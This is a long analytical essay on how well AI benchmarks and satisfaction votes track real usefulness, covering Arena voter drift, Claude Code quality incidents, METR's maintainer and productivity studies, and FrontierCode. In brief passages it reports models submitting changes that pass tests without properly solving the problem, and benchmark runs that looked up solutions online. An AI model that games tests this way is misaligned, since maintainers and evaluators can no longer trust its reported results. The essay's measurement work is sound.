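$$\text{both bad} \iff \max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

Suppose a voter values two answers at 50 and 65 and rejects any answer below 60. The voter picks the second. If that threshold rises to 70, the voter rejects both, although the second answer is still better by the same margin. The voter would also reject both if the threshold stayed at 60 but a closer reading exposed enough flaws to lower the second answer's value to 55. In the study, both cases count as voters becoming pickier. A third possibility is that the answers did get worse, perhaps because people asked harder questions or a company changed how it ran the model.

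To measure the change, the study compares each pair of models only with itself:

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta t + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

Here $\text{BothBad}$ is 1 if vote $i$ on pair $p$ rejects both answers and 0 otherwise, $t$ is the number of months since May 2023, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the vote. Each pair has its own baseline $\alpha_p$, so the slope $\beta$ measures only how verdicts on the same two models changed, and a strong new model joining the site doesn't by itself change it.

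### More rejections, but the same ranking

Voters became steadily harsher. In a regression, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The raw share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

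The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. Half of the votes were on pairs of models that Arena kept in circulation for about two months or less, so the 15-month trend is pieced together from many short, overlapping comparisons. The rise was 1.10 points a month among the few pairs that people judged over at least six months, most of which were open models from 2023.

The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while ties stayed level. When voters did choose in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. That rate showed no trend over seven months in which rejections rose by about 14 points. (The study calls a model stronger if it has the higher rating, calculated from its results against all opponents.) So it is unlikely that voters just stopped paying attention. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) warns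 that people who aren't rewarded for voting carefully may vote at random, but more random voting would have moved the stronger model's share closer to half.

The pattern is less clear in 2023. The stronger model's share of these votes fell by as much as 9 points in the first months, when Arena had few votes and a small set of early models. The claim that absolute verdicts drifted while relative ones held steady therefore rests on the data from 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast.

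### Better models, equally dissatisfied voters

Meanwhile, visitors to Arena were seeing much better models. The average rating of the models in each month's contests rose by 245 Elo points between May 2023 and August 2024. A model drawn at random from the August 2024 contests should score about 78% against one drawn from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of contests in August 2024, up slightly from 19.4% in May 2023.

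Chen, Zheng and Zhu liken this to a treadmill, but the comparison depends a good deal on the last month. The monthly share fell as low as 13.8% before peaking in August 2024. From 7 August, daily traffic jumped from about 5,800 contests to 7,500, and rejections of frozen pairs rose by almost 9 points, much too suddenly for slowly rising standards to be the cause. Leaving out that final week lowers the main estimate only to 1.56 points a month, so the general rise doesn't depend on it, but the near-perfect match between the first and last months looks partly accidental.

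In August 2024, voters were 17.8 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of unchanged models than in May 2023. As a rough estimate, if Arena had kept showing its May 2023 models, voters might have rejected both answers about 37% of the time, compared with the actual 21%. The newer models were therefore clearly better by the voters' own later standards, an improvement that satisfaction rates alone would not have shown.

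Comparing old and new models at the same date avoids the problem, because the same standards apply to both. For example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the newest frontier models in its agent ranking need correcting less often than other models.

### Did individuals become pickier?

Ratings of an unchanged product can fall because different people are rating it. Enthusiasts tend to buy first and like the product more than later customers do. If Arena's early voters were enthusiasts and its later voters were sceptics, rejections would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind.

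To test this, the study tracked how individual voters' judgments changed, using 24,508 people whose votes spanned at least a month. Their rejection rate rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived. On their first vote, those who arrived in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject the same pair than those who arrived in May 2023. Since they hadn't voted on Arena before, their standards presumably came from using AI elsewhere.

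However, a "voter" here is a network address. A whole office can share one address, and one person can use several. A voter who seems stricter than before may be a colleague using the same address, and an apparent newcomer may be a regular who has changed internet provider. This weakens the claim that individuals changed, though Arena's voters as a group clearly did.

The proposed cause is adaptation. According to a theory the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964, people judge a thing against a reference point formed by all their past experience of similar things. As models in general improve, that reference point rises, so an unchanged model seems worse. This would explain why even newcomers were stricter.

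The evidence that users became harsher because they had seen better models is weaker than the evidence that they became harsher. Arena picks the models, so how strong a model someone has just seen is largely random. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used this to check whether seeing a strong model made people harsher on their next vote, and found that it didn't. They argue, reasonably, that one more encounter should hardly move a reference point formed over months, but this leaves them without a direct test of exposure. The average rating of Arena's models also rose at an almost constant rate, so the data can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

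### Harder questions and other rival explanations

The obvious alternative explanation is that people learned to ask harder questions. The ranking could stay the same in that case too, since both models fail a hard enough question. Following the same voter over time doesn't rule this out, because the same person can move on to harder tasks. The public log leaves out the text of prompts and answers, but it includes details such as language, length and seven labels that a language model assigned to each prompt, for qualities such as complexity and creativity. The study repeated its estimate with these details held fixed, and with several narrower sets of votes.

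| Votes compared | Change in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | +1.71 |
| Same, adjusting for language, length and labels of the prompt | +1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | +1.30 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | +1.16 |
| Within periods between any two changes to the voting page | +1.03 |
| Same voter on the same pair | +2.30 |

The rise shrinks in some of these rows but doesn't disappear. The prompts flagged as recurring very often are the closest thing in the log to repeating the same questions. The estimate for them was 1.61, but there were so few votes that the true figure could be zero.

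Labels like these are crude. Two prompts can both count as "problem solving" when one is a school exercise and the other would occupy a specialist for a day. Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculated how much unrecorded features of prompts would have to matter, relative to recorded ones, to explain the whole trend. Their preferred assumption gives a factor of 36, but the factor falls to 2.7 if a full description of the prompts could explain a tenth of the variation in votes. The recorded features explain just 2%, so a factor of 2.7 seems possible. Harder questions probably account for some of the rise, but their share can't be measured without the prompts' text. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raises a related worry that old Arena comparisons stop representing present-day performance as prompts shift and the site retires models.

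A company might also change how it runs a fixed model, for example by using new hidden instructions or a shorter limit on answers. Such changes would often affect the length of the model's answers. Only 8 of the 40 models the study checked passed a strict test for stable length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, whose parameters anyone can download, grew about 6% longer each month, so either the way it was run or what people asked of it must have changed. Even so, rejections rose for the eight models that passed. They also rose, by 1.41 points a month, for pairs of dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic.

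Arena also edited its voting page 56 times over the period, according to its public code, and eleven of those edits were large. Rejections rose between the edits, and on average they jumped no more at the large edits than at dates chosen for comparison.

The study then tried to remove the drift. For each of 18 frozen models with plenty of votes, it used all the other models' pairs to estimate how much harsher the verdicts were each month, then subtracted that estimate from the model's own verdicts. Before this correction, 17 of the 18 seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19. People who run leaderboards can therefore keep a few frozen models in circulation to measure how far the standard has moved. The correction doesn't show why the standard moved, because harder questions would affect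 all the models together and it would remove that effect too.

### A higher threshold or a closer look

Users may rate an unchanged model lower because they expect more of it or because they notice more of its errors, and we can't tell which from the votes. If an answer delighted someone in 2023 by saving them twenty minutes, it still saves twenty minutes in 2024, when they have come to expect it. But if the answer always contained an error that they only noticed in 2024, it was never as useful as they thought. This happens to programmers who return to AI-written code and find faults they had overlooked.

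Arena's voters also chose to spend time comparing models, so ordinary users may have adapted more slowly or not at all. The votes studied end in August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model and well before coding agents became popular. According to AI Engineer, Arena has gathered more than 5.5 million text votes since 2023, so someone with access to them could check whether standards kept rising.

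### When the product really did change

Some complaints were about real changes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early evidence, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

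The June version of GPT-4 had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which stopped it from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the programs passed, up from 52% in March. The results therefore don't support the conclusion many people drew, that GPT-4 had got dumber. The June version was better for people who copied the code by hand, but it didn't work for those whose software ran the output automatically.

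The result on primes is also strange. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the paper, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. Its own test on 500 composite numbers suggested that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was checking whether the number was prime. The original paper was later revised to include 500 composites, and the March version is still clearly more accurate. The two findings are compatible because the reply used only composites without small factors. Most composites are divisible by a small number such as 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could often spot that. The June version ignored the request to reason step by step and just answered.

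The reply concludes that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nobody had shown a loss of underlying capability. James Zou, one of the paper's authors, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. But if a way of working that took a user weeks to develop stops working, the model has become less useful to that person until they find another, even if its underlying capability is the same.

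The clearest later cases come from Anthropic, which has twice confirmed users' complaints. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run the company's models. One fault sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August 2025. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault affected some people repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

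In spring 2026 the complaints were about Claude Code again. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make the tool faster.
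- From 26 March, a bug made the tool discard the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour, so Claude seemed forgetful.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages very short. One later test found that this lowered performance by 3%.

Anthropic had undone all three by 20 April. Programmers who called the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected. Willison, who had doubted the complaints of 2023, concluded that these were "grounded in real problems", though in the harness and not the models. A comparison of frozen models like the one on Arena would not have shown these problems, because the models had not changed.

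Small unannounced changes may be common even where a provider promises a fixed version. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a single letter every hour to 189 online model services for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each gave for the next token. They found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, a little over one a year for each service. Their method can detect a tiny adjustment to a model, or merely new hardware, so many of these changes may not have been noticeable to users.

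The timing of complaints can help distinguish a faulty product from stricter users. In 2025, complaints about Claude spiked on 29 August, the day a routine change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, whereas users' standards on Arena mostly drifted by a point or two a month. Timing isn't a reliable test, though, because Arena also had an unexplained jump in August 2024. Specific examples are better evidence. Anthropic's tests at first missed the faults of 2026, and the company credits users who posted reproducible examples with helping to find them.

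## Whether maintainers would accept AI-written code

The maintainers who look after a program may not want a code change even if it passes every automated test. In open-source projects, someone proposes a change through a pull request, and the maintainers either merge it or send it back. Their decision is a better measure of usefulness than a test score, because they will have to read and repair the code for years, and a change they must first rewrite may save them little work.

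SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI has since abandoned, uses tests to grade a model's change, with no maintainer involved. According to Epoch AI, tests that failed before the original human fix must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass. In March, METR (2026) published a study of how often maintainers would accept changes that pass these tests.

### METR's study

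METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The code came from five models released between June 2024 and September 2025, all of which Epoch AI had run in the same harness.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change they reviewed. This blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might remember an old fix or recognise a model's habits.

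Maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they normally would, but without their projects' usual automatic checks. METR told them that the changes had passed tests and asked them to overlook any missing new tests, which favoured the models. It counted every change that failed the benchmark's tests as a rejection. To check this assumption, maintainers looked at 31 failing changes for 27 tasks and found only one task where valid work had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found many more faulty tests, but it concentrated on tasks that the company's model often failed.

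The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although their projects had merged all of them before. Reviewers differ in taste, and a project's standards can change. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with an accepted change}}{0.68}$$

A model that produces acceptable changes for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Because the baseline comes from only 47 changes, its true value could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

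On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. The gap would be about 16 points if the true human baseline were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%, so a gap remains either way. Without the adjustment, METR's figures imply that maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

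The gap doesn't seem to come from maintainers rejecting changes over minor details. METR also counted how often maintainers judged a change to be at least 80% of the way to something they would merge. About 85% of the human changes met this lower standard, but the models' scores were again roughly half their test scores. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of this variation may reflect differences between reviewers.

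### Did acceptance improve more slowly than test scores?

METR fitted a straight line to each measure and found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error was 5.5, so the difference could fairly easily be due to chance. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that were state of the art at release, which excluded GPT-5. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

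A slower rise is still a rise, and METR's figures allow us to work out how large it was. Let $A$ be the yearly rise in the test score and $M$ the yearly rise in the unadjusted acceptance rate. The difference between them is 15.5 points before the adjustment and 9.6 after it:

$$A - M = 15.5, \qquad A - \frac{M}{0.68} = 9.6$$

The calculated rise in acceptance by maintainers is about 12.5 points a year, or 18 after the adjustment, compared with about 28 for the test score.

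This comparison avoids the shifting standards that affected Arena's votes, because the same maintainers judged code from old and new models during one study. They saw several solutions to the same task, so they might have become stricter or more lenient as they went, but METR checked and found no sign of either.

### What the maintainers objected to

The reasons for rejection changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the acceptance rate, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a disregard for the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality further. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

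A simple merge rate doesn't capture some of this progress because it counts all rejections equally. A maintainer can correct awkward style in a few minutes, but may need to start again if the code doesn't work, so a change rejected only for its style is much more useful than one that doesn't work.

The models also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards, and it doesn't claim the models were incapable of acceptable work. Its result is about how much usefulness we can infer from a test score when the model gets no feedback.

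The changes in the study were also small, with the human fixes altering about 17 lines on average. In an earlier study, METR (2025) had its own staff review one model's work on 18 much larger tasks, where the human changes averaged more than 500 lines. Those reviewers also marked the model down for missing tests and documentation, so we can't combine the two studies into a trend.

### Eight minutes instead of fifty

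METR also converted its results into time horizons at a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the benchmark's tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests, for 95 tasks | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
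| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

These horizons are much less certain than the merge rates. The benchmark gives only a range for how long each task takes a person, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and most of its tasks are short. If maintainers accept well under half of a model's changes overall, METR has to extend its fitted curve towards very short tasks to find the point where they would accept half. The fit also appears to use the maintainers' unadjusted decisions, in which case part of the gap comes from the same inconsistency that led them to reject a third of the human changes.

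METR is confident that tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but not that the horizon grows more slowly when maintainers judge the code. Its 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, which is too wide to be informative.

According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, argues that even a tenfold gap doesn't last long because capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, a sevenfold gap would take about 8 to 17 months to make up. This assumes that the horizon based on maintainers' decisions doubles as fast as the one based on tests, which METR's data can't establish. The test-based horizon would also have grown by then, so the maintainer-based horizon would only match the old test result.

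### The claim that models had stopped improving

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post published soon after METR's study, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same data. Its author looks at the merge rates and ignores the test scores. He sees a possible step up in late 2024 and no improvement after that, and concludes that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

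To avoid relying on his eye, he compared three shapes using leave-one-out cross-validation. This method removes one of the five models, fits the shape to the other four and predicts the merge rate of the missing one. After doing this for each model in turn, it averages the squared errors:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(y_i - \hat{y}_{-i}\right)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the merge rate of model $i$, and $\hat{y}_{-i}$ is the prediction for that model from a fit that leaves it out. The method penalises a shape that fits quirks in the data, because those quirks don't help predict a point left out of the fit. The square root of the error is roughly how far off a typical prediction was.

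| Shape | Error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Upward slope | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| One step, flat before and after | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Constant over the whole period | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The two shapes without a slope did better, which the author took as confirmation that merge rates had stopped rising. But the constant did best, and a constant would mean there was no step in late 2024 either. METR reports a large increase in acceptance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The overall rise of 12.5 points a year is also about three times the standard error we would expect from sampling 95 tasks per model. So the constant is probably the wrong shape for the period as a whole, and we shouldn't trust the test on the later part.

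The test is weak because it has only five data points, one of them much earlier than the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, and the other four models came out between February and September 2025. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet is left out, the step has no data from before it happened, and the slope has to be extrapolated back eight months from four models released within about seven months of each other. Even if progress had been steady, sampling error alone would typically put that prediction off by about 11 points. A constant has no slope to estimate, so with this much noise it would on average score better on the test even if the true merge rate were rising by as much as 9 points a year.

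We can also ask directly how well four models pin down the later trend. If maintainers accept changes for 30% of 95 tasks, the standard error of one model's rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{95}} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}.$$

The four release dates are close together, so the standard error of a slope through them is about 10.5 points a year. The true figure is somewhat smaller because the models attempted the same tasks, and differences in difficulty partly cancel out. For example, if different models' results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is about 9 points a year. These errors are 50% larger on METR's adjusted scale.

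A fitted slope of zero would therefore be compatible with a real rise of 15 points a year, and with a real decline. The same four models' test scores rose by about 20 points a year, and a rise that fast would be barely detectable in the merge data. But if maintainers had gone from accepting 30% of a model's work to accepting 60% during those months, we would see it in METR's results. The author is right that those results give little support to claims of dramatic progress during 2025.

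But his "over a year" goes beyond the data, because the apparently flat stretch lasted seven months and ended with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a postscript, he acknowledges that people were reporting another step up with newer models, and that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully. In Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), he describes himself as a pessimist about data who treats a slight positive trend as no trend. This is a reasonable defence against hype, but failing to find a trend in five points doesn't show that there was none.

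Commenters on the post objected that three of the five models were Sonnets, Anthropic's mid-range line, and that a series of each company's flagships might have shown a clearer rise. This objection seems only partly right. METR chose mainly Anthropic models because they had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed more tests than either flagship in the study. But GPT-5's weak code quality did pull down the later part of the series. The commenters were also right that the data stopped just before Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers associated with a jump in coding agents' abilities.

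Another commenter thought that models improve in occasional jumps while harnesses improve steadily. METR's study used one harness throughout, so it couldn't show improvements in harnesses.

### Pull requests in real projects

Researchers have much more data on pull requests that people actually submitted with the help of agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 of them from the AIDev dataset, all from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. Maintainers merged about 71% overall, but the rate ranged from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. They merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of changes meant to improve performance.

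These rates are higher than METR's partly because people chose which jobs to give the agents, could ask for revisions and could discard a bad attempt before anyone else saw it. Some may also have been merging changes into their own projects. Codex accounts for nearly two-thirds of the pull requests, so the overall rate mostly reflects how people used that product.

The merge rate also depends on how researchers count requests that are still open. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), a study of bug fixes, maintainers had merged 66 of Claude Code's 115 pull requests, closed 25 and left 24 undecided. The merge rate was 57% for all requests and 73% for those with a decision. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses a filtered version of AIDev and reports a rate of 68% for Copilot, compared with 43% in the full collection. It also notes that the agents'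 records cover different periods, from 11 active weeks for Copilot to 32 for Devin, so differences between agents may come from when and where people used them.

Comparisons with human work are less favourable to agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier research on AIDev which found that maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones in the same popular projects. It also cites Watanabe and colleagues (2026), who found the same for Claude Code even when they compared pull requests by the same people in the same projects. This controls for the person and project, but people may still give agents different jobs from the ones they do themselves. Rejection also doesn't always mean the code was bad. Ehsani and colleagues (2026) examined rejected requests by hand and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work,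 or builds or tests failed.

None of this evidence gives a good trend over time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimated merge rates by quarter, but the quarters appear to divide each project's own period of agent use, so the same quarter can fall on different dates in different projects. People may also give an agent harder jobs as they come to trust it, so the merge rate could stay level even as the agent became more useful.

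### Models released since November 2025

METR had not added newer models to its study by September 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark that Lu, Pan and colleagues presented in *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026). They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks, based on 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and set out what a change would need before they would merge it.

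Some of these requirements are blockers, and a change that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the requirements it meets, weighted by importance. One task required a single function through which the program would print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines without it. The output is identical today, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this requirement a blocker, so the change scored zero.

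Tests and a language model apply the criteria to the models' answers, with no review by a maintainer, and the evidence that they do so accurately comes from Cognition itself. A FrontierCode score also measures something different from METR's merge rate, because it gives partial credit for quality once a change has cleared every blocker.

In June the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 54.6%. The best score therefore rose by about 20 points in a few months if that figure is for the 100 hardest tasks, the set charted in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, or by about 3 points if it is for all 150. Either increase would be only a rough guide to progress in the models themselves, because the new version also gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online, and companies changed their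 harnesses along with their models.

Cognition made the benchmark harder in October. Tasks in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) need changes to 67% more files on average, and the criteria for merging are stricter. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, which had been within about 7 points of Opus 5.5, fell to 28.6% and 26.3%. Models with similar scores under one set of standards can be far apart under another, so choosing the best model may matter much more to a project with demanding maintainers than the older scores suggested.

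## How much faster developers work with AI

An AI-written code change that a maintainer would send back can still save time if fixing it is faster than writing it from scratch. The most direct way to test whether AI saves time is to give developers real tasks, randomly allow or forbid AI on each one, and time them until they finish.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR ran a trial of this kind from February to June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing anyway, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could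 use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. They reported their total time, including time spent on any changes that a reviewer asked for afterwards. The total therefore included the effort of using AI, so the trial comes close to measuring usefulness as defined earlier.

METR estimated the effect of AI with a regression of roughly this form:

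$$\log T = a + b \cdot \text{AI} + c \log F + \varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the time a task took, $\text{AI}$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for difficulty. The change in time due to AI is $e^b - 1$.

After adjusting for difficulty, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The unadjusted difference was larger, at 34%, because random assignment happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks.

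Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks actually took, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster than it is.

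Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also lost more time on the tasks they knew best.

These were experts working on old projects with strict standards and, on average, more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a lot. An earlier trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), asked programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server as fast as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot needed 56% less time. Both results can be right, because writing a simple web server from scratch is very different from fixing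 a bug in a ten-year-old codebase.

### The repeat of late 2025

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
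|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include no effect from AI. The change from the first row to the second is harder to attribute to chance, because the two estimates are about 2.3 standard errors apart on a logarithmic scale if they are independent. But the first row covers all 16 developers and the second only the ten who came back, so some of the change may come from who took part.

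METR calls the new data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to turn down the study.

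If developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, the trial understates the gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI shortens eight of them by 5% and halves the other two. AI saves 14% of the total time, but if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

Unfinished tasks probably biased the result in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the remaining times understate how long the work takes without AI. Task times were also hard to measure because developers who ran an agent often worked on something else while they waited, and it is unclear how much of the wait to count as time spent on the task.

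METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. The argument seems right, but it assumes developers know which tasks AI speeds up most, and the first trial gave some reason to doubt that. Developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they like having it, but they might like it because it makes the work less tiring, which is a benefit but doesn't make the work faster.

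A reanalysis of the published data offers a little evidence that the developers could partly predict where AI would save them more time. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the difference larger, and gives no margins of error, so the result is only suggestive.

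The savings also varied between developers, with the largest estimated at 25%. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which gives an overall saving of about 20%. The overall saving could be higher if many of the missing tasks were unlike any in the data, such as tasks cut from 20 hours to two, a saving of 90%.

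### Giving everyone AI

A study can avoid the refusals by letting every participant use AI. METR did this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November. It randomly assigned each participant to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or to the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster.

People using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Of all the results on developers' speed, this is the most direct evidence on whether newer models help more, because everyone did the same task and the models were assigned at random. But it was a small test of a method, and the task suits AI unusually well because anyone can run the script and see whether it got faster. Nobody knows whether Fable 5 would show the same advantage on a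 vague request in an old codebase.

### Speed and value

The speedups people report in surveys are much larger than those measured in trials. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time per task.

The survey also asked how much more valuable people's work had become, for example by asking how long they would have needed without AI to deliver something equally valuable. Depending on the wording, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times. One version of the question covered three dates:

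| Date | Median value of work, relative to having no AI |
|---|---|
| March 2025 (from memory) | 1.3x |
| March 2026 | 2x |
| March 2027 (forecast) | 2.5x |

Speed and value differ because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The speed-up is very large because building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the dashboard isn't very important to the project, and the researcher would never have spent that long on it. METR calls jobs like this "Cadillac tasks". A few of them can distort the measured speed-up for a whole week. If someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't change the speed of their other work, the week's speed-up is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$ times.

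In a note on the theory, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five. AI cuts a pull request to one hour but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer used to finish 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now finishes 4 of each. METR supposes that the value of a day's work is $\sqrt{\text{documents} \times \text{pull requests}}$, so a lot of one can't fully make up for a lack of the other.

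| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is the old day's work? | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.67x |
| How much more valuable is the day? | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24x |
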